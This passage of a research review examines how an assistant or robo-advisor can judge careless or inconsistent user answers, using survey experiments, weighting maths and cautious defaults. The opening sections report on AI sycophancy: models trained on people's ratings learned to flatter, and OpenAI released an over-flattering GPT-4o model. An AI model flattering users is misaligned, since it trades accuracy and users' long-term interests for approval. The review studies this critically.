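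Participants rewarded all three. After adjusting for length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and each extra point of specificity with a rating 4.9 points higher. Multiplying these by how much training changed each trait gives about 1.1 rating points for sycophancy and 2.2 for specificity. So people mostly rewarded something useful, but a model trained on their ratings also learned to flatter.

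Results from other experiments differ on how much people like flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. They may have known quite well what they were choosing.

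Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people disliked being challenged but did not prefer extra flattery. About 400 people discussed policy questions or improved an email with one of four versions of the same model, including one told to put accuracy before agreement. Participants found that version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but rated the flattering versions no higher than the ordinary one. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing back, the version told to prioritize accuracy was 82% accurate, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most flattering one.

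The participants were rating how the conversation felt. They had not seen the accuracy scores, and a question such as whether to adopt a four-day week has no correct answer to check a response against. So these ratings need not conflict with surveys in which people often say they want truthfulness from AI.

OpenAI relied on such ratings when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. The model had done well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. It later called this "the wrong call". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

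Nothing suggests that the users in the trial answered carelessly. They may well have enjoyed the responses, as they said. But the company wanted to know whether the model would serve people well over months, and it can't learn that from a rating of a single response.

People can also change their minds about a response after acting on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed conversations in which Claude risked distorting users' beliefs or making personal decisions for them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In some conversations, users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The researchers did not show that these users had given a thumbs-up, so this evidence is only suggestive.

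### Which answers deserve trust?

An assistant should trust users' answers most when they are about things the user can see, such as whether a response is too long. The evidence for this comes from people reacting to real responses, so it would be better to ask Ruth after she has read a few than during setup. Even then, her answer may apply only to responses like those.

Broad priorities can help with broad decisions, such as which model to use, but not with length or layout. They also do little to distinguish people when nearly everyone shares them. In PRISM, participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100 on average, and factuality at 89. People's explanations of why they want help deserve less trust, because people can know what they want without knowing what made them want it. A thumbs-up is good evidence that someone liked a response when they read it, but weak evidence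 that they will be glad of it in a month.

A mismatch between Ruth's slider settings and her ratings is weak evidence that she set the sliders carelessly, because careful people often show one too. Suppose that 10% of users set their sliders carelessly, and that their ratings contradict the sliders in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for careful users. Among 1,000 users, 80 careless and 450 careful ones would show a mismatch, so seeing one would raise the chance that Ruth was careless only from 10% to 15%. An assistant that ignored the sliders after every mismatch would usually be ignoring users who had set them carefully.

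## Can better questions and a second look correct poor answers?

A system can try to get a better answer instead of ignoring a doubtful one. Ruth's broker could change its form so that fewer people answer badly, or show her an answer again and let her revise it. Researchers have tried both, mostly in surveys and laboratory experiments, and have found it much easier to change how people answer than to show that the new answers are better.

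### Making the questions easier

Ruth has to say what she would do if her account lost a fifth of its value in a month. The broker could instead write, "Your account falls from $10,000 to $8,000 in a month. What would you do?" Ruth would not have to work out a fifth, and would be less likely to think the question was about a single share. If Krosnick is right, easier questions should also reduce satisficing. The change has almost no downside, as long as the amounts are close to what the customer has.

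Asking fewer questions can help too. *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) reports six experiments. In one, some people got seven questions near the start of a survey, and the rest got the same seven after about 60 other questions. People answered too fast more often when the questions came late. But a five-question form has little to cut, and a score based on fewer answers is less reliable. The best questions to remove are those that don't affect the portfolio, unless the broker uses them to spot contradictions.

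Explaining things in advance may help less than hoped. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave a randomly chosen half of 596 students a lesson on probability before they chose between retirement investments. The students who had the lesson contradicted themselves 5.6 times on average, compared with 6.0 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

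Reversing the options for half of the customers would correct an order effect only on average. Shuffling them could confuse Ruth, because the options run naturally from selling to buying. But order doesn't sway everyone. Benjamin and colleagues showed some students the options for every decision in reverse order and found no general tendency to choose the top one.

A "don't know" option would let Ruth admit that she has no view, but it would also let her skip the question without thinking about it. Conrad and colleagues cite research in which people gave more "don't know" answers online than to an interviewer in person, which suggests that some people use the option to save effort. A broker could make it less tempting by responding to a "don't know" with an example or explanation, so that choosing it doesn't end the question.

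### Slowing people down

The main remedy Conrad and colleagues tested was a warning to people who took less than 0.35 seconds per word to answer. It read, "You seem to have responded very quickly", and asked whether they wanted to go back and reconsider. Ruth's question has 16 words, so the limit would be 5.6 seconds, and her two-second answer would have triggered the warning.

Without warnings, between 37% and 85% of people answered at least one of seven questions that fast. Among people who did so, warnings reduced the number of fast answers by 10% to 24%. A single warning worked about as well as one after every fast answer. In the four experiments that recorded whether people gave up, at most 2.4% of the fast respondents in any group did.

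In one experiment, the researchers also asked half of the participants to promise at the start that they would read each question carefully. Almost all (99%) promised, and they answered 2.0 questions too fast on average, compared with 2.4 in the other half. Making the promise takes one click.

The slower answers were not clearly better. That experiment used arithmetic questions, such as how many people out of 100 would get a disease if the chance was 10%, so the researchers could check the answers. With warnings, 22.6% of people got at least six of the seven questions right, compared with 22.0% without. Fast respondents who changed their answers were no more accurate than those who didn't. Warnings seemed to help people with some college education but no bachelor's degree (22.2% compared with 16.0%). Accuracy was slightly lower with warnings among people with either more or less education,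 so this benefit may be due to chance. The promise had a clearer effect among graduates, raising the share who got at least six questions right from 26.8% to 38.8%.

Sun, Caporaso and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Prompt Interventions on Web Survey Response Rate*, tested similar warnings in an American health survey. The warnings reduced speeding and straightlining, but only one of 40 survey estimates changed significantly, no more than expected by chance at the usual 5% level. Individual answers could still have improved, because upward and downward corrections may have cancelled out in the estimates.

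A warning also does little harm when it is a false alarm. The veteran trader who answers in two seconds would see it too, but he could confirm his answer with one tap. If the broker silently discounted his answer instead, he would have no chance to object.

A form can also force people to wait. Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues (2014), in *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down*, compared three ways of doing this in a Mexican survey panel, with 200 to 250 people in each group. The first blocked the "next" button until people had had time to read the page at 250 words a minute. The second showed the question, then the options, then the button. The third revealed the text letter by letter.

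To measure contradictions, the researchers asked the same 16 questions about drinks twice, with the scale reversed the second time, and added three pairs of opposite statements about cars. They then added up the number of scale steps by which each person's answers disagreed. The table gives the average of these totals.

| | Ordinary survey | Blocked button | Page in steps | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
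| Median time (minutes) | 23 | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Disagreement (scale steps) | 15.2 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| Never straightlined | 90% | 92% | 94% | 97% |
| Gave up | 35% | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| Complained about speed | 8% | 29% | 32% | 41% |

Showing the page in steps gave the best balance, reducing disagreement by almost a quarter without making more people give up. Most of the improvement came from fewer people contradicting themselves badly, and the typical person changed little. With the blocked button, some of the improvement may have come only from impatient people leaving before the end. In other versions, people first set their own reading speed. Most set a slower speed than the standard one, and the blocked button then raised the share who gave up from 30% to 47%.

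Splitting a question into steps can also backfire. One page asked people to pick five options in each of three columns, but the next column appeared as soon as they had picked one, so many people moved on too early. Only 3% passed an attention check in the page's ninth row, compared with 24% in the ordinary survey.

On Ruth's form, the question would appear for about four seconds before the answer options. This would prevent her from answering immediately, but she could spend the time thinking about something else.

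### Showing people their own contradictions

Benjamin and colleagues went further and showed people where their answers were inconsistent. Cornell University students chose between imaginary investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. The researchers presented the same choice in several ways. For instance, one screen might show two 50% chances in a row, and another the equivalent 25% chance. Anyone who cares only about the final amounts and their probabilities should choose the same investment both times.

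The program then went through each student's contradictions one at a time:

1. It put both choices on one screen and stated which investment the student had picked each time.
2. It asked whether the two situations were different enough for different choices to make sense, or whether the choices should be the same.
3. If the student said that different choices made sense, the program left both alone and asked why.
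4. If the student said that they should be the same, it asked which one better represented their preference. The student could still decide to keep both or to switch both.
5. It showed the student any revised choice, asked them to confirm it, and asked why they had changed it.

Next, the program looked for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Students could rank the options or decline to. The program then repeated the whole process once.

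The program also asked about pairs of choices that already agreed, to see how often students would change an answer just because they were asked about it. The main results come from 237 students who returned two to four weeks later for a second session. They brought contradictory choices into agreement 46.0% of the time, but changed choices that already agreed only 1.9% of the time. By the end of the second session, the share of possible contradictions that they made had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%.

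One kind of contradiction was about as common at the end (14.2%) as at the start (13.9%). Some students chose differently depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment. They may care about what they have given up, in which case these choices did not need correcting.

On average, students revised slightly towards the riskier investment, but they may have been correcting mistakes rather than becoming bolder. In a model that separated risk aversion from random error, average risk aversion showed no clear change, while the variance of the errors fell by about 70%. According to the model, most of these students preferred the riskier investments from the start, so many of their cautious choices were mistakes, and correcting them meant switching to the riskier investment.

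The procedure took far longer than any sign-up form could. Students spent about an hour on the survey in each session, and the researchers paid them $40.25 per session. But a broker could adapt a single screen. Suppose that Ruth, who has $10,000 to invest, says in another answer that she could not accept losing more than $1,000. The broker might write:

> You told us that you would buy a lot more if your account fell from $10,000 to $8,000. You also told us that you could not accept a loss of more than $1,000. Would you like to keep these answers or change anything?
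>
> *Keep both / Change the first / Change the second / Change both / I'm not sure*

This wording doesn't call the answers inconsistent or suggest which one is wrong. "Keep both" has to be a real option, because Ruth might hate such a loss and still see it as a good time to buy. Each option should take about the same number of taps, so that no choice lets her finish sooner. The broker could also vary which answer comes first, and sometimes ask about two answers that agree. Some customers would have to answer an extra question, but the broker would learn how many people change an answer just because they were asked about it.

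### Correcting a mistake or following a hint?

People may revise an answer to please whoever is asking. The 1.9% figure shows that the Cornell students did not change their choices whenever the program asked about them. But the screens for contradictory choices also pointed out the contradiction, and students may have taken this as a hint to change their answers. Students said they had chosen what the researchers seemed to want in only about 1% of their explanations for revised choices, though someone eager to please might not admit it.

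Students probably didn't make these revisions to avoid more questions. Those who said different choices made sense got one follow-up question, while those who said the choices should be the same got several. A student trying to avoid questions would therefore have kept the contradiction, at least until the program raised it again.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people would follow any rule a researcher offered them. They first offered 110 people, mostly students, rules that could choose between lotteries on their behalf. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should get A instead of C. The researchers also included deliberately silly opposites, such as a rule that would give this person C. About 85% of people accepted each sensible rule, and about 10% accepted each silly one.

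Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. The researchers paid them according to one of their decisions, picked at random. The researchers also ran an online version with 500 people and a single, harder rule: someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when both are mixed with the same chance of getting a third lottery.

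| Conflict with | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible rules, laboratory | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Silly rules, laboratory | 33% | 35% | 20% |
| Sensible rule, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Silly rule, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

In the laboratory, people changed their choices more than twice as often to follow a sensible rule as to follow a silly one, so they were not simply obeying. Online, that difference disappeared. The online comparison includes only people who had accepted the rule, and those who accepted the silly one may not have understood it. But a broker's customers, reading on their phones, may understand no better than those participants did. If the broker told them that their answers broke a rule, some would change good answers to fit a bad rule.

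People also get tired of revising. In a version where turning down a rule cost $1, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. A broker that raised every small mismatch would probably get less careful replies about the important ones.

Later studies cast doubt on how many contradictions are mistakes. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the silly rules, whose presence may have made the sensible ones look better. They also used more neutral language and let people review all their choices, including those that broke no rule. Of the violations they could classify clearly, nearly 70% were intentional, meaning that people kept breaking the rule and in the end did not want to follow it.

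However, Herweg and colleagues picked lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. For example, someone who hates regret might avoid a lottery that was better overall because it could leave them with nothing when the other would have paid €30. Their method could also count some careless people as deliberate rule-breakers. Someone who rejected a rule without understanding it, and then clicked through the review without changing anything, would look the same as someone who had thought it over.

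Bayle, Dubois and Varaine reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the rules. They concluded that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, both fairly simple. They suggest that people may not recognise that they have broken a harder rule even when someone points it out. Ruth's broker therefore has good reason to state the contradiction in dollars and avoid any general principle about risk.

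### Waiting before asking again

People may correct a hasty answer if they have a little more time. Benjamin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people could keep changing their choice for 20 seconds. Their first choices showed a known bias, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, but their final choices did not. In another experiment, people answered 25 questions about risk twice and could then revise some of their answers. Their average score on an index of consistency, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

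Asking for reasons is another way to make people pause. In two studies that Benjamin and colleagues review, people who had to write down their reasons were less swayed by the wording of a risky choice. But other research found that giving reasons can lead to worse decisions when a choice depends on feelings, as Ruth's choice partly does.

The Cornell experiment also offers some evidence that reflection makes choices slightly more stable. Students' initial choices in the two sessions matched 68.1% of the time, and their reconsidered choices matched 72.2% of the time. Among students who saw the same amounts of money in both sessions, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. Reflection did much more to remove contradictions within a session. In the first session alone, the median number of contradictions fell from six to two.

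The experiment can't show what waiting does on its own, because it had no group that waited without first reconsidering its choices. Some of the contradictions had come back by the start of the second session. The researchers paid students to return, and 86% of those invited did. A broker that asked customers to come back in two weeks would lose many of them.

A shorter wait might be enough for Ruth, who would have remembered her deposit ten minutes later. The broker could ask her the question again the next day, in different words and without showing her the first answer, because it would be too easy to agree with.

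### Helping people form a preference

If Ruth has no settled view, more time may not be enough for her to form one. Saracay and colleagues argue that an AI agent should help users form preferences by teaching them what they need to know. For some features, such as price, a question is enough. For others, people need to see examples before they know what they like. And they need an explanation before they can form some preferences, such as for one fabric over another.

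In a ten-question study of 25 sweater shoppers, 44% of participants had features in all three categories. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone. An agent therefore can't decide in advance which questions a particular user will need help with, so it should let the user ask for help.

The researchers also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated users who started with few preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 94.3% accurate when given a user's full preferences at the start. When it instead had up to five turns of conversation to help users develop their preferences, they ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. No model exceeded 56% in these conversations. Some assistants found the right item, but the user picked another because the assistant had described it poorly or taught the user too little.

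Each of these simulated users has a target item, and the right example or explanation always produces a preference that fits it, so they can't be misled the way a person can. A real person's preference may depend on which examples she sees. Ruth may decide that she would sell if the broker shows her a chart of a past crash that stops at the bottom, but that she would buy if the chart continues to the recovery. A broker that earns more from risky products would have a reason to show her the longer chart.

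A fairer display would give the dollar amount of a fifth of her savings and show both a quick recovery and one that comes years after she needs her deposit. We can't tell from the sweater study whether preferences formed with such help would last, because participants only imagined a purchase.

An AI interviewer can also ask people to expand on a vague answer. *Dynamic Surveys* (2026) describes a survey in which a language model reads a person's first answer and writes a follow-up question. One respondent wanted courses that better matched the industry. The model asked which courses were outdated and what to add, and the respondent named the courses on AI and language processing and suggested topics such as building chatbots. The second answer is much easier to act on. But a person with no real view can also supply details when asked, so more detail doesn't prove a firmer preference.

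The evidence on such follow-up questions is mixed. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites two studies suggesting that follow-up questions produce deeper answers, but says the quality of the questions is unclear. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewer asked ten open questions, then three to five more about answers that were unclear, inconsistent or otherwise revealing. Some participants also answered four fixed follow-up questions, so that the researchers could separate the benefit of tailoring questions from the benefit of asking more of them. The paper's subtitle, "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies", suggests that even an hour of good questions might reveal what sort of person Ruth is without revealing what she would do in a crash.

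### When the revised answer should count for more

Two answers that agree after a revision can both be wrong. Suppose 100 customers contradict themselves, and one of each customer's two answers reflects their real view. If 46 of them change one answer to match the other, as in the Cornell experiment, and 80% of those keep the right answer, about 37 customers end up with two right answers and 9 with two wrong ones, and all 46 pass a consistency check.

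The case for using Ruth's revised answer is strongest when she knew or remembered something the second time that she had missed the first time. If she changes "buy a lot more" to "sell some" because she had thought the question was about a single share, she was answering a different question the first time. If she has just remembered the deposit, her first answer left out a fact that matters. The broker should ask why she changed her mind, but a good reason isn't proof, since Wu's participants gave good reasons for choices they had never made. A deposit due next spring is easier to check, because it should also affect how long she says she can invest.

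A revised answer should count for less if the screen favoured it, or if it came at the end of a long series of corrections. In those cases, the broker could ask again a few days later without mentioning either answer. If Ruth gives the revised answer again, it probably wasn't just a reaction to the screen.

Sometimes the first answer should stand. The veteran trader might see the speed warning, assume he has done something wrong, and choose a more cautious option, even though he has learned nothing new about himself and his first answer drew on two real crashes.

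The hardest case is a person whose preference changes because of the questions. In the Cornell experiment, students gave this reason for 38% of their revisions and said they had made a mistake in 46%. If Ruth says the questions changed her preference, neither of her answers describes a view she held when she opened the app. Her revised answer is still the better guide if she knew the relevant facts when she gave it, but she formed that view only minutes ago and has not yet seen her savings fall.

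## How should a system act on an answer it doubts?

Even after a second question, Ruth's broker may not know whether she meant what she said, but it still has to trade at some level of risk. It could use her answer as it stands or throw it out, as survey researchers often do. Either way, it treats a guess about whether she was paying attention as a certainty. If that guess is wrong, the broker either invests her savings based on a stray tap or ignores the best information it has about her.

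### Weighting the answer

Suppose the broker asks Ruth to rate her willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and she quickly taps 9. Customers' true ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the random error in a careful answer has a standard deviation of 1. (These figures are invented, and they make the question more reliable than real self-ratings, at 0.8 compared with about 0.61.)

If Ruth answered carefully, 9 is still probably a little too high, because far more customers have a true rating of 8 than of 10. The best estimate is

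5 + [2² / (2² + 1²)] × (9 − 5) = 8.2

with a variance of 0.8. If she answered carelessly, the 9 contains no information about her, so the best estimate is the average customer's 5, with a variance of 4. Suppose that, having seen her answer, the broker puts the chance of carelessness at 30%. Then

estimate = 0.7 × 8.2 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.24

variance = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 0.3 × (8.2 − 5)² ≈ 3.9

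The last term of the variance comes from not knowing which case applies, and it makes up more than half of the total. Ruth's answer moved the estimate by more than two points but left the broker almost as uncertain as before, when the variance was 4.

| Rule | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 9 literally | 9 | 2.6 |
| Assume she was careful | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Discard the answer | 5 | 3.0 |
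| Weight by the chance of carelessness | 7.24 | 2.0 |

Weighting is only slightly better here than assuming she was careful, because she probably was. If the chance of carelessness were 50%, the weighted estimate would be 6.6, and trusting her answer would be as bad as discarding it.

The 30% chance of carelessness has to take the answer into account. Before seeing it, the broker might have put the chance at 15%, based on the customer's speed and her other answers. Someone who taps at random picks 9 about 9% of the time, but only about 3.6% of careful customers would pick it. A 9 therefore raises the chance of carelessness to about 31%, whereas a 5 would lower it to 8%. If the broker then discounted the 9 again for being extreme, it would count the same evidence twice.

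Careless answers are not always spread evenly over the options. Ertuna and colleagues compared careless and attentive students and found systematic differences that fit a tendency to agree with whatever the item said. If 20% of careless customers tapped 9, the chance that Ruth was careless would be about 50% instead of 31%. A broker would need to know how careless customers answer its own form, which it can't learn from a survey with different questions.

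Survey researchers already use weights of this kind for group averages. Ulitzsch, Shin and Lüdtke (2023), in *Accounting for careless and insufficient effort responding in large-scale survey data*, reanalysed the PISA 2018 questionnaire answers of more than 400,000 students. They used the time each student spent on a screen to estimate the chance that the student had answered it carelessly, and gave the answers less weight the higher that chance was. The estimated chance averaged 6%. The weights typically changed a country's average by only 0.01 on a standardised scale, but by 0.17 on one set of questions where the estimated chance averaged 17%.

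The weights are reliable only if careless and careful response times follow the expected distributions. For one set of questions, the method estimated that 90% of answers from Italian-speaking students in Italy were careless, which the researchers attribute to response times that did not fit the model. They also had not tested the method on single questions like Ruth's. The study concerned averages, where weight taken from one student goes to other students. In Ruth's case, it goes to the average customer, who may be very different from her.

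A hasty answer falls between the two cases, because Ruth read the question but her error is probably larger. If the standard deviation of her error were 2, an answer of 9 would imply a rating of 7, and the broker could include this as a third possibility. Weighting does not help if Ruth has not yet formed a preference.

### Why the average is not enough

Another customer, Omar, carefully sets a slider to 7.8. The estimate of his true rating is also 7.24, but its variance is only 0.8. An agent that stored only the estimate would treat him and Ruth alike, although the chance that the true rating is below 5 is under 1% for him and 15% for her.

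Storing the variance as well would help, but the system would still underestimate the risk to Ruth. A bell curve with her average and variance gives a chance of under 2% that her true rating is below 3. Keeping the two cases separate gives 5%, and a bold portfolio would hurt people with such low ratings most.

Keeping the cases separate also lets the broker reinterpret the first answer when a second one arrives. Suppose Ruth answers again the next day, this time carefully. If she says 9, the chance that her first answer was careless falls to 6%, and the estimate rises to 8.5. If she says 4, that chance rises to 97%, and the estimate falls to 4.3.

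### When is another question worth asking?

A second careful answer would reduce the variance of Ruth's estimate from 3.9 to less than 0.8 on average, but Omar's only from 0.8 to 0.44. The same question is therefore more than eight times as useful for Ruth. The broker should ask if

L × (expected fall in variance) > κ

where L is the cost to the customer of each unit of variance, and κ is the cost of asking. If L is $5 a year and the nuisance of a question is worth $3, another answer is worth about $16 for Ruth and $2 for Omar, so the broker should ask only her. The gain would be smaller if she were still distracted, which is a reason to wait before asking.

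Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues (2019), in *Robo-advising*, built a model of the choice between asking and acting. In each period, the market is in one of several states, such as calm or volatile, and the robo-advisor either picks a portfolio or asks the investor to pick one. In the version they simulated, a portfolio is worth

u = E[X] − θ Var[X]

to the investor, where X is its return and θ is her risk aversion in that state of the market. If the robo-advisor asks, she receives the value of the portfolio she picks, minus a cost κ for her time.

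The investor makes mistakes. Each choice she makes reflects a random level of risk aversion whose average is θ, and the robo-advisor can work out that level from the choice. In each market state *s*, it asks her a set number of times, C(s), averages the levels, and from then on picks portfolios for that state itself.

Alsabah and colleagues proved that this method eventually does almost as well as a robo-advisor that knew θ from the start. If C(s) is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ its expected reward is within ε of the best possible in all but a limited number of periods. That number is at most of the order of

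(τ² r_max ΣC(s) / ε) × ln(1/δ)

where τ is how many periods ahead the reward is measured, r_max is the largest possible reward in one period, and ΣC(s) is the total number of questions.

The more erratic the investor, the more questions the guarantee requires. To find θ with probability 1 − δ on a scale with steps of size ξ, the robo-advisor needs at most

1 + 4σ² / (δξ²)

answers in each state, where σ² is the variance of her mistakes. In the simulations, mistakes ranged up to 3 points either way and ξ was 0.1. For 90% certainty, the formula then gives about 12,400 answers per state. This bound is very conservative, since it covers every possible pattern of mistakes, and a good portfolio does not require the exact value of θ. In the simulations, with five questions per state, the robo-advisor came close to the results of the all-knowing one within two years.

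Alsabah and colleagues used only simulated investors, whose mistakes were designed to average out. Response-order effects don't average out. Suppose each answer has a random error of one point, and listing the boldest option first adds another half a point every time. The typical error in the average is 0.71 after four answers and 0.54 after 25, and it never falls below 0.5. Alsabah and colleagues say they could easily extend the analysis to investors who consistently overstate or understate their preference. But the robo-advisor would need to learn the size of that error from another source, because a cautious investor who always overstates her boldness makes the same choices as a bolder one who doesn't.

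The timing of questions can also cause errors that don't cancel out. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models clients who overstate their tolerance for risk after the market has done well and understate it after the market has done badly. Asking often catches real changes in a client's life, but each answer then depends heavily on a few weeks of returns. Over longer gaps, the market's ups and downs partly cancel out.

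A simplified version shows the trade-off. If the client's circumstances add *a* to the error for every month without an answer, and recent returns add *b/T* when answers are *T* months apart, then the total

aT + b/T

is smallest when T = √(b/a). If returns come to affect her answers so strongly that *b* quadruples, the broker should wait twice as long between questions. Capponi and colleagues likewise find a single best frequency, which is lower for clients with stronger biases. They point out that the robo-advisor Wealthfront allowed clients only one change of risk score a month, and encouraged those who attempted more than three in a year to try another investment manager.

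### Which question should come next?

A system can learn more from a few questions if it chooses each one based on the earlier answers. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters*, by Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, describes a method that starts with a range of possible preferences and the probability of each. After every answer, the method updates these probabilities and asks whichever question should be most informative. Chapman and colleagues tested it on 2,000 people in a representative American survey with real payments. It measured risk preferences more accurately and quickly than established methods, and the results were more stable over time. This is good evidence that adaptive questions work on real people, but participants who are paid according to their choices have a reason to concentrate that a customer tapping through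 a form may not have.

Bose and colleagues applied the same idea to AI assistants. When two simulated users gave different answers to the same question, the system changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, depending on the subject. For example, after a user rejected a conversational tone, the system asked about formal definitions. A careless first answer could therefore also lead the system to ask the wrong questions afterward.

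In this test, the system's knowledge of the average user mattered more than the answers. On a scale from 0% (no knowledge of preferences) to 100% (full knowledge of a user's preferences), responses based on average preferences scored 72% to 82% without asking any questions. Five adaptive questions raised this to between 77% and 87%. So when a system doubts an answer, falling back on a good estimate of average preferences may do less harm than one would expect, at least for the style of a response.

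Bose and colleagues did not test noisy, inconsistent or changing answers. A natural repair would be to build carelessness into the model's probability for each answer:

P(answer) = (1 − c) × P(answer | careful) + c × P(answer | careless)

Here *c* is the chance, before the system sees the answer, that the user answered carelessly. A surprising answer would then have less influence, and the system could reconsider it as later answers came in.

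Without a term like this, one mistaken answer can have a lasting effect. Chen and Liu (2024), in *A Robo-Advisor System*, ask users to choose between pairs of lotteries and keep every utility function consistent with all their choices. A single mistaken tap could rule out the function that best describes the user. The system then selects a pessimistic, neutral or optimistic function from those that remain. More data about the user would not show which attitude to take towards the remaining doubt.

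### Should a system in doubt be cautious?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that you should use a person's own attitude to risk when you know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this rule, her Risk Principle, in relation to AI agents. Buchak gives the example of a driver who discovers that the seat belts in the back of the car don't work. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but can repair the belts and arrive late without it, even if all of them would rather have taken the risk. The idea is that you owe a stronger justification to someone who ends up badly off than to someone who only misses a gain.

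Ruth's attitude is only partly known. One way to extend the principle to her case is to treat excess risk as worse than excess caution. If each point of excess risk is four times as bad for a customer as each point of excess caution, the best level is the one with a 20% chance of exceeding the customer's true rating.

| | Ruth (a doubtful 9) | Omar (a careful 7.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 7.2 | 7.2 |
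| Best level if both errors are equally bad | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Best level if excess risk is four times as bad | 5.8 | 6.5 |

This rule lowers Ruth's level by two points and Omar's by less than one, so caution is greatest where the broker knows least. Buchak's principle does not determine the number four, so someone still has to choose it.

The most obvious objection to a cautious default is that customers may miss out on returns. Alsabah and colleagues assume that in an ordinary market, shares earn 0.875% a month and safe assets 0.2%. At those rates, $10,000 would grow on average to about $17,600 in ten years with 40% in shares, and to about $24,200 with 80%. A customer who wanted the bolder portfolio but got the default would miss about $6,600 in gains. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that treating a missed gain as much less important than an equal loss already assumes strong risk aversion.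 The objection is weak for Ruth, who needs her money next spring. Over six months, the bolder portfolio would earn only about $170 more on average, while its value would swing twice as much.

A cautious default can also be paternalistic. The principle requires the broker to follow Ruth's attitude to risk once it knows it, so a broker that demanded near-certainty about that attitude could overrule almost anyone. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish two ways a person's attitude to risk might matter to her. If it is only a strategy for getting what she wants, an agent with a better strategy could serve her well. But if she cares about the risks themselves, an agent that takes risks she would have refused harms her even if the bets pay off. By the same reasoning, an agent that refuses risks she wanted to take also deprives her of something. They add that the choice of default partly reflects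 the developers' attitude to risk, and a firm that fears complaints about losses might present its caution as concern for the customer.

It isn't always clear which choice is cautious. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that someone who always picks the safest investment will almost certainly have less money at retirement, which may be what she fears most. They also imagine a self-driving car that speeds because its passenger hates being late. If Ruth's agent books her a flight, a cheap non-refundable ticket is cautious if she worries about money but risky if her plans may change.

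How cautious a system should be also depends on how many decisions it makes. Many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but more would accept a hundred of them, since the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. An agent that refuses every such bet across hundreds of small decisions could be far more cautious than its user would be if she considered the decisions together.

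The case for one cautious default is even weaker when it covers many people. Buchak (2026) still argues that taking risks for someone else is closely connected with distributing benefits and burdens among people. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that her earlier approach to that connection, when extended to uncertain outcomes, can recommend choices that go against everyone's preferences. This objection does not refute the advice about a single stranger, but it gives a broker reason to be wary of deriving one policy for all its customers from that advice.

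### Small steps and later corrections

The broker can avoid some of these problems by not deciding everything on the first day. It could invest a tenth of Ruth's money, keep the rest in safe assets, and return to the question a week later. On the same assumed returns, holding 40% in shares instead of 80% costs about $6 a week on $10,000, so a short delay is cheap. But the arrangement needs an end date, because if nobody reviews the temporary default, it will remain her portfolio for the full ten years.

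Small steps have limits. The agent can't undo a non-refundable booking, and selling shares after a fall turns a loss on paper into a real one. Small stakes may also reveal little about large ones. Ruth may panic when she loses $2,000 even if she stays calm when she loses $20. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 1980 study by Binswanger in which farmers in India became more cautious as the stakes rose when choosing between lotteries, whose prizes sometimes exceeded a month's income.

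Bose and colleagues recommend letting users correct the preferences a system has inferred, and telling them when a response is based on inference. Ruth's broker could show her the risk level it is using, the answer it came from, and how many dollars she might lose. This would be most useful if she reacted to the dollar amount, since it is easy to approve a label such as "growth investor" without thinking. But people often overlook a wrong record of their own choices, as they did in Wu's experiment, so Ruth's silence about her profile would be only weak evidence that it is right.

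Ruth's later actions can also correct the profile, but they may be as impulsive as her answers. Suppose shares fall by 10% and she orders her agent to sell everything. The agent should carry out the order, because it is her money, but it need not conclude that she will always be this cautious. It could treat the sale as one noisy observation and ask her about it when the market is calmer.

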